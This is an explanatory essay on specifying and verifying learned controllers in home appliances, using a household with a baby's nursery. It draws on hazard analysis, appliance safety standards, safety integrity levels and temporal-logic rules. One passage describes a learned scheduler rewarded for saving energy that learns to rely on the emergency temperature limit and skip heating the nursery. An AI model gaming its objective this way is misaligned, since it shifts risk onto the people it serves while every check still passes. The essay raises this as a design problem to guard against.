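# Specifying and checking the behaviour of AI in devices that cannot hold a conversation

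## What changes when a device can neither be asked nor told

Many household appliances, including some thermostats, ovens, locks, beds and vacuum cleaners, contain a small computer that reads sensors and controls what the appliance does next. Their makers increasingly add machine learning, so part of the behaviour comes from patterns in data instead of rules an engineer wrote. Someone who uses a chatbot can type what they want and ask why they got something else, but someone who uses a heater has only a dial. This difference affects how people specify a device's intended behaviour and how they check that the device behaves that way. The intended behaviour is what the people responsible for the device or affected by it want it to do, and what it must never do.

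### The control loop

In an invented home, two adults live with a baby. Electric panel heaters warm the living room, the adults' bedroom and the nursery, and each room has a temperature sensor and a motion sensor. A dial on the hallway wall runs from 15 to 25 °C in half-degree steps, with one button and one light beside it. The controller is the software that reads the sensors and switches the heaters. The heaters are its actuators, the parts that change the physical world.

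The controller repeats four steps, perhaps once a minute. First, it senses that the nursery is at 18.2 °C and that nothing there is moving. It then estimates what no sensor measures directly, such as whether anyone is in the room and how fast the room loses heat. Next, it decides what to do by comparing the estimate with a setpoint, the value it is set to hold, such as 20 °C. Finally, it acts by switching the heater on. The room slowly warms, and the next reading starts the loop again.

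In symbols, write $y_t$ for the readings at step $t$, $u_t$ for the command that the controller sends, and $g$ for the goal. Then

$$\hat{x}_t = f(y_1,\dots,y_t,\;u_1,\dots,u_{t-1}), \qquad u_t = \pi(\hat{x}_t,\, g)$$

where $\hat{x}_t$ is the estimate, $f$ is the procedure that produces it and $\pi$ is the decision rule. In a plain thermostat $f$ just passes on the latest temperature, and $\pi$ is a comparison: heat if the reading is below the setpoint. Machine learning can replace $f$, or $\pi$, or both. It can also fill in part of $g$, when the controller works out a setpoint from what people have done before.

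Recent research systems use learning for different parts of the task. Past commands appear in $f$ because a heater that came on ten minutes ago has barely changed the thermometer reading. *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026) handles this delay with a learned model that predicts occupancy and indoor temperature together from past observations and commands. The controller uses the prediction in its next decision. *Experimental study on surveillance video-based indoor occupancy measurement with occupant-centric control* (2026) uses learning only to estimate occupancy. Software counts people in camera footage and passes the count to a conventional controller, which simulates the coming hours with a simple heat equation, picks the best series of setpoints, and repeats the calculation at the next interval with fresh readings. *From Thermal Preference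 Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention* (Ihianle, 2026) uses learning twice, first to predict each participant's thermal preference and then to train a policy that chooses interventions based on those predictions. Errors in the preference model therefore become part of the policy's training objective.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for finding hazards in complex systems, presents much the same loop. It calls the estimate a "process model" and describes its contents as the controller's beliefs. In a heater, these beliefs are a few stored numbers, and the loop keeps using them even if they are wrong.

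### What the machine can perceive, and what the user can see of the machine

*Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985) is the classic account of why such loops and their users get out of sync. Suchman recorded pairs of new users using a large Xerox photocopier with a computerised help system, and set out each session in four columns: the users' actions that the machine could not detect, the actions it could detect, what the machine showed the users, and the design rationale for showing it.

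In one session, two people wanted four copies of a three-page document. The copier needed the whole stack in its feeder, but they put in only the first page. The sensors detected paper, which satisfied the instruction, and the copier printed four copies of page one. One user asked aloud whether it had made four copies of the first page. The display showed only that the copies were ready, which fitted both the user's understanding of the procedure and the designer's. So the user put in page two. The program would not continue until someone cleared the feeder, and the users saw no reason to clear it because they thought page two belonged there.

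Suchman drew two limits from cases like this. The machine has access only to the traces of people's actions that its sensors pick up. The user has access only to what the machine displays, and must guess at the rationale. New users also had to discover that the copier responded to their doing a step, not to their saying they had already done it. Likewise, when an adult in the example home mutters "just for tonight" while turning the dial, the device registers only the turn.

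The second limit can cause trouble even when the device is working correctly. Another pair expected five copies of a bound document, got one, and concluded that they had made a mistake. The copier was making a master copy first, as its designers intended. A heater can mislead in the same way. An adult sets it to 21 °C, feels no warmth after a quarter of an hour, and turns the dial higher.

Yang and Newman (2013) interviewed owners of the Nest thermostat for *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* and argued that learning makes both limits worse. The device has to separate lasting habits from passing events, and its behaviour changes while the owner is trying to understand it. They doubted that more sensors would be enough, since some routines are unstable and some events are too rare to form a pattern.

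### The channels that remain

Without conversation, six channels connect the household, the maker and the controller.

| Channel | In the example home | What does not get through |
|---|---|---|
| Factory defaults | 19 °C by day and 17 °C by night, which the maker chose before the sale | Anything about this household |
| Settings | The position of the dial | Which room, for whom, for how long |
| Observed behaviour | Motion in the living room at 06:40, none in the nursery | Whether the nursery is empty or the baby is asleep |
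| Overrides | Someone turns the dial from 19 to 22 °C at 21:10 | Who did it and why |
| Signals from the device | The light is off, steady or flashing | Why the heater came on |
| Records | A log of temperatures, commands and dial turns | What anyone felt or meant |

An override is a person's direct change to what the device is doing. In this home, people use the same dial for settings and overrides, so the controller cannot distinguish a lasting preference from a one-time change. An adult can also override a heater by unplugging it, in which case the controller detects only that the room is not warming.

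The dial has 21 positions, so one turn conveys at most $\log_2 21 \approx 4.4$ bits, plus the time of the turn. A light with three states conveys about 1.6 bits. A finer dial would not help much, because it still would not convey why the person turned it, and there are many possible reasons. Korus-Du, Stevens and colleagues (*Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes*, 2026) reviewed 541 studies of home heating and found that the same override can point to a prediction error, a wish for control, a compromise between residents, care for someone vulnerable, or a schedule the household cannot afford.

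Pathak, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments*, sent short surveys to the phones of adults in 20 American households, some right after a thermostat change and some at random times. In 220 responses, people gave a motive for a recent action. Discomfort with the temperature figured in 118 of them, but 47% were at least partly about something else, and in 19 the motive was another person (one full answer was "Wife"). These figures cover windows, clothing and fans as well as thermostats, so they don't show the motives for thermostat changes alone. Even with written answers, which a device that cannot converse doesn't get, the researchers could not assign a clear motive to 14 of the responses.

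Even a thermostat setting can be a poor guide to the temperature someone wants. For *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) interviewed Michigan residents and found two folk theories of the thermostat. In one, which is roughly right, the thermostat compares the room's temperature with the setting and switches the furnace on or off. In the other, the dial works like a gas tap, and a higher setting makes the heat come faster. Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans held this valve theory. One interviewee, Bill, would turn the dial up high when he was cold and turn it down again a little later. A controller that took Bill's high setting for the temperature he wanted would overheat his house. But Bill also thought this habit faintly sinful, and sometimes he set a comfortable temperature and waited. On those days his settings would look like those of a neighbour who held the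 other theory.

The dial doesn't show why someone turned up the heat. A controller can infer the reason for some people from the room temperature, because they turn up the heat whenever it falls below a certain point. But *CityLearn v2* (2024), which describes a simulator for managing energy in groups of buildings, cites a case study in which 7 of 20 occupants raised their setpoints with no correlation to any environmental variable.

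Some people rarely adjust their heating, so their dial settings give a device little evidence of what they want. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* reports on 12 months of radiator settings from 47 flats, where 24.5% of households had little or no interaction with their controls. These households may have been content, but they may equally have found the controls confusing or got used to the cold. Energy records are ambiguous in the same way. Korus-Du and colleagues point out that low consumption can mean an efficient home, a frugal one, or one where people are harmfully cold.

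### Apps and voice assistants

A phone app extends some of these channels but does not add a new one. It can offer a setpoint for each room, a weekly schedule and a readable history of when the heating ran and for how long. The owners whom Yang and Newman interviewed had all of this except the separate room setpoints, but they could not get any explanation of what the thermostat had learned or why it had acted.

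Voice assistants are harder to classify because they do hold a conversation, but adding one to a device leaves most of the difficulties above in place. Suppose one of the adults tells a smart speaker that the baby has a cold and the nursery should stay warm tonight. A language model turns this into a command, "nursery 21 °C", and sends it to the heating controller. The command leaves out the cold and the "tonight" unless the maker included fields for them. If the adult later asks why the heater went off at three, the assistant can compose a fluent answer from the log. That answer may be right, but it may have no connection to the calculation that switched the heater off. The heating therefore counts as conversational only if people's words reach the steps where the controller estimates and decides, and its explanations come from those same steps.

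### Whose goal it is

So far we have treated "what the household wants" as if it were a single thing. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to start by listing everyone with a stake in a system, asking what each of them values, and turning each value into a loss to prevent. The list of stakeholders in the example home is long, even though the system is only three panel heaters.

The adult who bought the system wants a lower bill. The other adult gets up for the baby at night and wants the nursery warm and the hallway bearable. The baby has the most at stake in the nursery but cannot adjust the heating. A guest wants a warm living room for two nights and would prefer that the system not learn from the visit. The landlord cares about damp and frozen pipes, including in weeks when the home is empty. The energy supplier would like the heaters off at six in the evening, when demand peaks. The maker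 wants a product that sells, complies with the law and draws few complaints. These goals give the maker decent reasons to serve the household, but they are not the same as the household's interests.

These aims can conflict in everyday use. Suppose the buyer sets 18 °C at 22:00 and the other adult sets 21 °C at 22:20. A controller that averages the two will hold 19.5 °C, which neither of them asked for, while one that follows the latest setting favours whoever adjusts it last. Korus-Du and colleagues observe that thermal comfort standards give reference conditions but do not specify whose preference should govern a shared home. They also warn that smart controls can favour the account holder. This is often the person who installed the app, who may not be the one at home and cold.

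In some programmes for cutting peak demand, the electricity company itself changes a home's thermostat setpoint for a fixed period. Residents can change it back, but they lose the incentive payment if they do. Pathak and colleagues cite an evaluation in which up to 30% of participating households overrode the change. A controller that learns from dial turns could treat each override as an ordinary temperature preference, when part of it was an objection to the company changing the setting.

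### Three ways to end up with a cold nursery

At three in the morning the nursery is at 15 °C. Quite different faults could have led there.

The stated goal may have been wrong. Suppose the maker told the controller to keep the home's average temperature at 19 °C using as little energy as possible. If the living room and bedroom are at 21 °C and the nursery is at 15 °C, the average is 19 °C. The controller has met its specification, but the specification didn't account for the baby's need for a warmer room.

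The device may instead have misread what people wanted. For a week the baby slept at the grandparents' home, and the adults turned the dial down to 15 °C every night. The maker's goal of following the household's preferences was reasonable, but the controller inferred the wrong preference from that week's settings.

A device can also fail to do what was specified. For example, the goal and the setpoint may both be right, 19 °C in the nursery all night, but the sensor hangs just above the heater and reads 19 °C while the air around the cot is at 15 °C. A heater switch that sticks open is the same kind of failure. So is an occupancy model that classifies a room with a sleeping baby as empty, if the specification called for heating occupied rooms. If it called only for heating rooms with motion in them, the goal was wrong.

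This division builds on *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), which distinguishes the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (the stand-in that the designer writes into the system) and the revealed specification (what the system is seen to do). A wrong goal is a gap between the ideal and design specifications, and a failure to perform is a gap between the design and revealed specifications. Misreading needs its own category when the design specification amounts to "find out what these people want and do that", because the device can misread what they want even if the maker writes that instruction correctly and the hardware works perfectly.

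Each fault needs a different remedy. A wrong goal has to be rewritten, and testing the device against its specification will not expose the error, because the device will pass. A device that misreads the household needs better evidence, or less confidence in the evidence it has. A badly placed sensor has to be moved. A complaint from the household does not show which remedy is needed, since the log gains the same entry in each version of the cold nursery, a turn of the dial at 03:05. Korus-Du and colleagues note that even a valid report of discomfort does not identify whether the cause lies in the sensing, the prediction, the heater or the building.

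## Finding the hazards and deciding which functions must be trusted

Hazard analysis starts with the outcomes that nobody can accept, such as the cold nursery. The analysts work back to the commands that could produce those outcomes and put a limit on each one. The limit applies whatever the reason for the command, because the maker could never list every possible cause. People must be able to trust the functions that enforce these limits, so that the rest of the software can occasionally be wrong without hurting anyone.

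### From losses to limits

Leveson and Thomas's handbook teaches System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts first name the losses and hazards. They then map who controls what, look for commands that would be unsafe, and work out how each could come about.

A loss is anything the stakeholders refuse to accept. In the example home, someone could fall ill or get burned, the building could catch fire or its pipes freeze, and the household could run up a bill it cannot pay. A hazard is a state of the device or home that leads to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. A freezing night does not count, since the maker can do nothing about the weather. A nursery below 16 °C with a baby in it does count, and so do a nursery above 24 °C and a heater casing hot enough to scorch a blanket. (These temperatures are only illustrative. A real maker would take them from medical advice and product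 standards.)

The map of controllers includes the learned scheduler, the adults, the maker and the energy supplier. The scheduler, which has learned when to heat each room, commands the three heaters. The adults command the scheduler through the dial, the maker can change it with a software update, and the energy supplier can ask it to cut demand. Any of the four can leave the nursery heater off, but of them only the adults ever go into the room.

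Next, the analysts ask when it would be unsafe to give each command, withhold it, give it too early or too late, or continue it for too long.

| Command to heat the nursery | When this is unsafe | Limit | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given | The room is already above 24 °C and the baby is in it | No heating above 24 °C, wherever the dial stands | Nursery heater off |
| Not given | The room is below 16 °C and the baby may be in it | Heating on below 16 °C, whatever the occupancy estimate | A plain thermostat holding 18 °C |
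| Given too late | Heating starts at exactly 16 °C, and the room goes on cooling while the panel warms up | Heating on from 16.5 °C downwards | A plain thermostat holding 18 °C |
| Kept up too long | A blanket hangs over the heater and the casing keeps getting hotter | Power off when the casing reaches its rated maximum | Heater off until an adult resets it |

The second column matters most. Leveson and Thomas insist that each entry state the context, because a command is rarely dangerous in itself. Turning the heater off in an empty room in June, for example, is harmless. The table omits combinations that endanger nobody. Heating the nursery at four for a seven o'clock start only wastes money, so "too early" has no row.

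The last step is to explain how each unsafe command could arise. The one in the second row could arise without any broken part. The occupancy model could mistake a sleeping baby for an empty room, the sensor above the heater could read too high, or the supplier's request could arrive on the coldest evening of the year when nobody has programmed an exception. A broken part could also be the cause, if the scheduler sends the right command but the switch has stuck open.

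### Why switching off is not always safe

For a saw, an oven or a gas burner, engineers can usually make "off" the safe state. It is also right for the heater under the blanket. For a nursery in winter it only buys time, and a simple model shows how much. With the heater off, the room drifts towards the outdoor temperature:

$$T(t) = T_{\text{out}} + (T_0 - T_{\text{out}})\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

Here $T_0$ is the starting temperature and $\tau$, the time constant, describes how slowly the room loses heat. If the time constant is 20 hours and the nursery starts at 19 °C with 0 °C outdoors, it cools to 16 °C after $20 \times \ln(19/16) \approx 3.4$ hours. "Off" is therefore safe for an evening repair but not for a whole night.

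Leaving the heater on at a fixed level does no better. Over a long period the room settles at $T_{\text{out}} + P/k$, where $P$ is the average heating power and $k$ is the heat the room loses for each degree it is warmer than outside. If $k$ is 40 watts per degree, 720 watts holds the nursery at 18 °C when it is 0 °C outside. When it is 10 °C outside, the same 720 watts takes the room to 28 °C. The permitted band is only 8 degrees wide, and the outdoor temperature can change by more than that in a week, so no constant command is safe. This is why the table gives a plain thermostat as the safe state, and why a controller that loses its nursery sensor needs a second sensor to fall back on.

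Safe states can also conflict. When the blanket trips the casing limit, the heater goes off and the nursery starts to cool. Preventing a fire has to take priority, because fire can kill within minutes and the cold takes hours. But someone then has to act within those hours, and both adults are asleep, with only a silent light on the hallway wall to alert them. This is a defect in the design, found before anyone has built the product. The maker needs to add a sound, or some other source of heat for the nursery.

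### Software classes A, B and C

After finding the limits, the maker has to decide how much proof each piece of software needs. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the two most relevant standards. IEC 60335-1 covers household appliances such as the panel heaters. IEC 60730-1 covers automatic controls. Its current edition, *Automatic electrical controls* (2022), applies to controls "in, on, or in association with" household equipment, which includes the box in the hallway.

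Annex H of IEC 60730-1 sorts control functions by how much safety depends on them. Intertek's *What Product Development Teams Need to Know* (2026), a test laboratory's guide to the annex, describes three classes. Nobody relies on a class A function for safety, so it needs no functional safety evaluation, although the hardware must still not cause a fire or a shock. A class B function prevents fire, shock or injury, and must tolerate any single fault. A class C function prevents special hazards such as an explosion. It must also tolerate a second fault, which usually takes two channels, or one reliable channel with independent monitoring.

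For classes B and C, the evaluation has three parts. Engineers list the ways each component can fail, then insert faults to check the list. They test the control's safety functions before and after exposing it to electromagnetic interference. They examine how the maker specified, wrote, tested and versioned the software, and how the software detects faults in its own microcontroller. Intertek adds that the duties continue after certification, with control of firmware versions and tests of the safety functions on the production line.

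Sources draw the boundary between class B and class C differently. IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2007), an interpretation sheet for an older edition of IEC 60335-1, classes software as B if a hazard requires both a software failure and another fault in the appliance, and as C if the software failure alone is enough. Microchip's *Software Classes*, a chip maker's note, likewise reserves class C for code that prevents hazards without any other protective device. On this reading, a software temperature limit is class B if a thermal cut-out backs it up and class C if nothing does. Intertek goes by the kind of hazard instead, so a limit that guards against an overheated room would be class B in both cases. The standard for the particular product may settle the matter. For example, the standard for temperature-sensing controls, in the version IEC (2018) lists, has its own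 requirements for class B and C functions.

A bigger gap is that Annex H, as Intertek points out, does not explicitly require a hazard or risk assessment. A function's class depends on which hazards the maker has identified, so without an assessment a function can end up in class A simply because nobody recorded the harm it could cause. The standard for the end product may require an assessment, and many makers do one anyway.

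IEC is also drafting a fourth class. *Automatic electrical controls* (2026), a draft amendment to IEC 60730-1, adds "class Ae" to the functions that an operating control can provide. (An operating control regulates equipment in ordinary use, rather than protecting it when something goes wrong.) Makers would have to declare class Ae functions in their technical information, and the draft refers to separate provisions for them on fault assessment and software, and to an Annex U. Ae looks like a step between A and B, since class A needs no functional safety evaluation, but the text could still change. Voting closed on 27 March 2026, and European publication is forecast for July 2027.

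The draft class is not a class for AI, which has a separate entry in the responsible committee's business plan, IEC (2026). The plan brings controls that run partly in the cloud within the committee's scope, but its only commitment on AI is to "consider new requirements", with the target date listed as "ongoing".

### Remote communication and updates

The learned scheduler will probably receive updates over the internet, and the appliance standard has started to cover this. Its Annex R contains the rules for evaluating software that protection depends on. IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2020), the sixth edition of IEC 60335-1, added the management of external communication software to Annex R and revised the communication entries in its fault tables. It also added an Annex U, unrelated to the one in the class Ae draft, on unauthorised access and failed transmissions over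 public networks.

According to UL Solutions' *IEC 60335-1, Ed. 6, Annex U*, a guide from another testing company, an appliance's safe operation must not depend on remote communication, and its local controls must always take priority over remote ones. If the broadband fails, the nursery's upper and lower limits must still work. An adult using the dial must be able to override the phone app and the energy supplier. The appliance must identify anyone who connects remotely, verify their identity and check that they have permission to act, with cryptography protecting the exchange. The annex does not cover privacy, and it does not apply if the appliance meets the safety requirements without relying on software.

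How much of the scheduler Annex U covers depends on how the maker divides the program. The annex applies to downloads of software that safety compliance depends on and, as UL Solutions explains, to any other software that the maker has not separated from it. IEC's *Amendment 1* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of software: safety-related software, which implements safety functions; non-safety-related software, which serves only the appliance's ordinary purpose; and communication software, which connects the appliance to public networks. Makers separate software by partitioning it into modules with defined interfaces. The separation can be physical, with two microprocessors, or within one microprocessor that keeps separate routines, dedicated memory, and timing and error checks.

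If a learned scheduler shares an undivided program with the temperature limits, every download of a retrained model falls under Annex U. The 2007 interpretation sheet also required manufacturers to repeat the evaluation and tests after any software change that could affect the results for protective circuits. With weekly retraining, a manufacturer might have to repeat the laboratory tests every week.

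### Keeping the learned scheduler in class A

IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, ranks designing out the hazard as the first way to reduce a risk, followed by guards and protective devices, and then information for users. The home needs a guard because a heater too weak to overheat the nursery would also be too weak to keep the baby warm on a cold night. With the heat loss assumed above, a 600-watt heater can raise the room only 15 degrees above the outdoor temperature. The room could still reach 25 °C on a mild day at 10 °C, but the same heater would leave it at 15 °C on a freezing night.

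Suppose first that only the scheduler keeps the nursery from reaching 30 °C. If its model goes wrong, the room overheats without any other fault. The scheduler is then class C under the 2007 rule, and still class B if the maker goes by the kind of hazard. The maker would have to show what the software does after a hardware fault, and produce the specification and tests for each module. An engineer can do this for the few lines of code that compare a temperature with 24 °C, but it is much harder for a learned model, because nobody wrote down the behaviour that the evaluators are supposed to check.

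Suppose the maker now moves the limits to a separate component with its own temperature sensor and its own control of the heater's power (a later section covers its design). If the scheduler calls for 30 °C, the component cuts the power at 24 °C. The nursery now overheats only if both the scheduler and the component fail. The component prevents injury, so it is class B. Safety no longer depends on the scheduler, so it moves to class A, where the maker can retrain it as often as it likes.

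This argument holds only if the two parts are actually separate. If both read the same badly placed sensor, one error makes both fail. If the scheduler or a remote update can rewrite the figure of 24 °C, the limit is no better protected than the scheduler's other settings. A switch between the scheduler and the heater can only interrupt power, so it can enforce the upper limit but not the lower one. To hold 16 °C, the component also needs a way to turn the heater on when the scheduler has turned it off. This requirement is easy to overlook because familiar protective devices, such as fuses and thermal cut-outs, only switch things off.

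The 2025 amendment waives the minimum number of switching cycles for certain controls if the appliance still meets the standard with the control short-circuited or out of action. A maker can use the same test to check its decisions about which functions must be trusted, and this would settle most arguments about the scheduler. The maker would fix the scheduler's output permanently on, then permanently off, and see whether the nursery stays between 16 and 24 °C. If it doesn't, safety still depends on the scheduler.

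### How often the limit itself may fail

The appliance classes depend on which faults a design must survive, and they set no limit on how often it may fail. IEC 61508 sets such limits through four safety integrity levels, or SILs. For a function that has to work continuously or often, each level sets a range of dangerous failures per hour, which are failures that leave the function unable to protect. For a function needed no more than about once a year, each level sets the average probability that it will fail when needed.

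| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Probability of failure when needed | Upper bound for 100,000 homes in continuous use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | 8,760 failures a year |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | 876 |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | 88 |
| SIL 4 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | 9 |

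The last column multiplies the hourly failure rate by 8,760 hours and 100,000 homes. One failure in a million hours sounds negligible for a single home, where it means one failure in 114 years, but a successful product is used in many homes. These figures cover random hardware failures. Software does not wear out, so the standard instead prescribes development methods that get stricter with each level. How much evidence is needed to support such a rate is a question for testing.

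For a limit that rarely has to act, the number of dangerous events is roughly the number of times it has to act multiplied by the probability that it fails. Suppose the limit fails once in every hundred times it has to act, and the scheduler would otherwise overheat the nursery once in ten years. Each home then has a dangerous event once in a thousand years on average, and 100,000 homes have 100 a year. If an update makes the scheduler try to overheat the room once a year, the total rises tenfold to 1,000 a year, even though the limit is unchanged and the scheduler is still in class A.

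### How a technical report classifies uses of AI

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), technical report TR 5469, has a category for this case in its classification of AI uses by how close they come to a safety function. At usage level A1, the AI is part of a safety-relevant system and can make that system's decisions. At A2, it is part of such a system but cannot make decisions, for example when it only runs diagnostics. Levels B1 and B2 cover AI that engineers use only while developing the system. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, and the report gives the example of a technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. At level D, the AI is outside the safety function and has no effect on it, because the maker has separated it and constrained its behaviour sufficiently. These letters run in the opposite order to the appliance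 classes, in which class A is furthest from the safety function.

A maker would like to put the learned scheduler at level D, but whether it belongs there depends on what it learns. If the maker rewards it for saving energy, it may well learn not to heat the nursery at night, because the emergency limit always turns the heat on before the room reaches 16 °C. The limit then acts as an ordinary thermostat every night, so it has to meet the per-hour figures, its switch wears faster, and the scheduler is at level C. To keep the scheduler at level D, the maker has to count how often the limit acts and treat a rising count as a defect in the scheduler.

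The report's second scale classifies the AI technology itself. Engineers can assess class I technology under existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for class II, but engineers can identify extra methods that make up the difference. For class III, they know of no sufficient methods. A small decision tree that an engineer can read in full might qualify for class I, but a large neural network probably would not. A separate limit lets the heater's maker largely avoid this question, which seems to me the best argument for having one.

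A technical report gives information but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC are preparing a follow-up, the technical specification TS 22440. ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* for part 2, which covers guidance, describes a joint working group of AI and functional safety experts. Its scope includes AI within a safety function and conventional safety functions around a system that uses AI, as in the nursery. Part 3 will contain worked examples. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, the project's listing, shows part 3 as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. A committee draft can still change a good deal, so a maker cannot yet certify anything against it.

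### Harm without a fault

Functional safety was developed to deal with faults. ISO/IEC recount that engineers first worried about random hardware failures, then turned to systematic failures, the errors people introduce during design and development, when software took over safety functions. Driver assistance exposed a different problem, in which the system fails without any fault that an engineer could find or a self-test could detect. A camera can meet its data sheet and the recognition software can run exactly as its developers wrote it, yet the car can still fail to recognise a pedestrian against a low sun.

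ISO 21448, published in 2022 for road vehicles, deals with this under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It covers harm caused by the limits of a sensor or algorithm, gaps in the specification, and misuse the maker could have foreseen. Engineers sort driving situations by whether they are known or unknown and whether they are hazardous. They change the design to make the known hazardous situations safer, and they test widely to find the unknown ones. ISO/IEC reports that the mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it, but it names ISO 21448 as a standard with AI-related content.

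The sleeping baby is a problem of this kind. The motion sensor correctly reports no movement, and the occupancy model correctly applies what it learned from thousands of still, empty rooms. Annex H's inserted faults would not reveal the danger, because it exists even when every part works. A heater maker does not have to follow a standard for cars, but it can copy the exercise and list the situations in which working sensors lead to the wrong conclusion, such as a baby asleep, a guest reading, or a cat in an otherwise empty room.

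### A device that works perfectly towards the wrong aim

In this home, the separate component's temperature limit works at least as well against a wrong aim as against a bad measurement. This matters because a learned heater is arguably more likely to go wrong by pursuing an aim nobody would endorse than through the injuries and faults these methods address. Two of the three cold nurseries resulted from a wrong aim. In one, the maker had set a goal of a 19 °C average, and in the other, the scheduler had learned the wrong preference from the week at the grandparents' home. The component would have stepped in before the nursery reached 16 °C in both cases, because it responds to the temperature regardless of the cause. In the third case, where the sensor was above the heater, the component would have helped only if its own sensor was better placed.

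But it works because someone listed the cold nursery as a hazard, which the standards might not have required. IEC's appliance standard covers hazards that appliances present, and a heater that is off presents hardly any in the usual sense. The standard also generally excludes people, including children, who cannot use an appliance safely without supervision. A test laboratory would certainly check the casing limit, but I doubt it would ask about the 16 °C.

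The objection is stronger inside the limits. Suppose the scheduler gives too much weight to the bill and holds the nursery at 17 °C all winter. The baby sleeps badly and one adult is up half the night, but every limit holds and every component passes its tests. IEC 61508 defines harm as injury or damage to health, property or the environment, so bad nights, a high bill or a schedule that suits only the adult who installed the app would hardly count. STPA covers more, because the analysts can enter any loss that a stakeholder names. They would still struggle to have a simple component detect such a loss, because no temperature marks the point at which the heating starts to favour one adult over the other.

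The maker also can't solve this by tightening the limits. If the component kept the nursery between 18 and 20 °C, the scheduler could do little harm there, but it would have almost nothing left to decide, and the household would effectively have an ordinary thermostat with a setpoint chosen by someone else. The limits have to be wide enough for families with different preferences. In this home they are eight degrees apart, and the nursery's temperature will be between them for nearly every hour of the year.

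## Writing what the household wants as rules that can be checked

The limits from the hazard analysis keep the nursery between 16 and 24 °C, but they don't specify what the heating should do within that range, and they don't cover the windows, the hallway or the bill. To check whether a device does the rest of what a household wants, someone has to write those wishes down precisely enough for a computer to test. For home devices, people mostly use trigger-action rules, which have the form "if this happens while that is true, then do this". Owners build them from menus on platforms such as IFTTT, Samsung SmartThings and Home Assistant, a practice called trigger-action programming.

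These rules are harder to get right than they look. *AutoTap* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of someone who wants the window to stay closed while it rains and writes "if it begins to rain, close the window". The rule runs only when the rain starts. If another rule opens the window ten minutes later to let in fresh air, or someone opens it by hand without noticing the weather, nothing closes it again.

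### Rules and properties

What this person wants is a property, a statement that must hold at all times, whatever rules or learned models are running. Engineers write properties in a temporal logic, a formal language for what must always, never or eventually happen. In linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes sequences of separate steps, the wish becomes

$$G(\text{raining} \rightarrow \text{window closed})$$

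"Raining" and "window closed" are each true or false at every step. The arrow means "if … then", so the statement in brackets is false only when it is raining and the window is not closed. When it is not raining, the statement is true whether or not the window is closed. $G$ stands for "globally" and means that the statement must be true at every step.

Other operators refer to the next step ($X$), to some step now or later ($F$, for "future") and to everything up to a certain event ($U$, for "until"). With $\neg$ for "not" and $\wedge$ for "and", the same wish can also be written as $\neg F(\text{raining} \wedge \neg\,\text{window closed})$, meaning that it is never raining while the window is open. A single log entry can refute this property, but no finite log can refute $F(\text{window closed})$, which requires only that the window be closed at some point. Logicians call properties that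 a finite log can refute "safety properties", whether or not they concern anyone's safety.

To find out which properties people want, Zhang and colleagues asked 71 owners of internet-connected devices to imagine a home with 27 of them. Each owner wrote ten statements that should hold at all times, "with only occasional exceptions, if any". Nearly all the statements fitted seven templates. Half of the participants saw sample statements first, which considerably changed the share of statements that fitted each template.

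| Template | Example | Share without samples | Share with samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state always or never holds | The fridge is always on | 40.6% | 14.7% |
| An event never happens | The thermostat never goes above 75 °F | 24.1% | 14.5% |
| A state lasts at least or at most a set time | Lights stay on for 30 seconds or more | 0.9% | 7.5% |
| Several states always or never occur together | The washing machine and dishwasher never run at once | 0.3% | 0.2% |
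| A state always or never holds while another does | The stove is off if nobody is home | 1.6% | 7.5% |
| An event happens only, or never, during a state | The window never opens while the air conditioner is on | 26.3% | 40.7% |
| An event always or never follows another within a set time | The door locks after someone comes in | 5.3% | 13.8% |

When people saw no samples, almost two-thirds of their statements had no condition. The rain wish fits the fifth template, which few people used unprompted. The seven templates are therefore better evidence of what people can express than of how often they want each type of behaviour.

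In a second study, Zhang and colleagues gave each of 78 people a menu for writing either rules or properties, and seven tasks from a set of 14. The people writing properties were right more often on every task, and the difference was statistically significant for five. In one task, a robot vacuum kept getting stuck on the drawstring of open curtains. Preventing this takes two rules, one for when the vacuum starts and one for when the curtains open. Under 5% of the rule writers produced both, while over 55% of the property writers solved the task. The groups did about equally well on tasks that needed only one rule, such as keeping a room from getting too hot.

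Some people made a mistake specific to properties by writing that the open curtain and the running vacuum should *always* occur together, which would start the vacuum whenever anyone opened the curtains. The comparison is also probably biased in favour of properties, because the tasks came partly from the statements collected in the first study.

*Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming* (McCall, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports a later survey with less encouraging results for temperature. In it, 174 smart-home users filled in the blanks of ready-made templates. They were right 74% of the time for a rule about a window in the rain, 51% for a dryer that must not run before five o'clock, and 28% for a room that should stay below 73 °F at night. Nobody who tried the template "Whenever … make sure that …" for the temperature rule got it right.

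### From a property to a set of rules

AutoTap, the software that Zhang and colleagues built, takes a property and generates rules that enforce it. It works in three steps.

1. It maps everything the devices and their surroundings can do. Rain and a window have four combined states (dry or raining, open or closed), and the events that lead from one to another are rain starting or stopping and the window opening or closing. The software combines this map with a second diagram that recognises violations of the property.

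2. It finds every event that leads from a permitted state into a forbidden one. Here there are two: rain starts while the window is open, and the window opens while it is raining. Blocking both is enough to enforce the property. Blocking nothing else leaves people free to do whatever they could do before, such as opening the window on a dry day. Without this second requirement, a rule that kept the window shut all year would also count as a solution.

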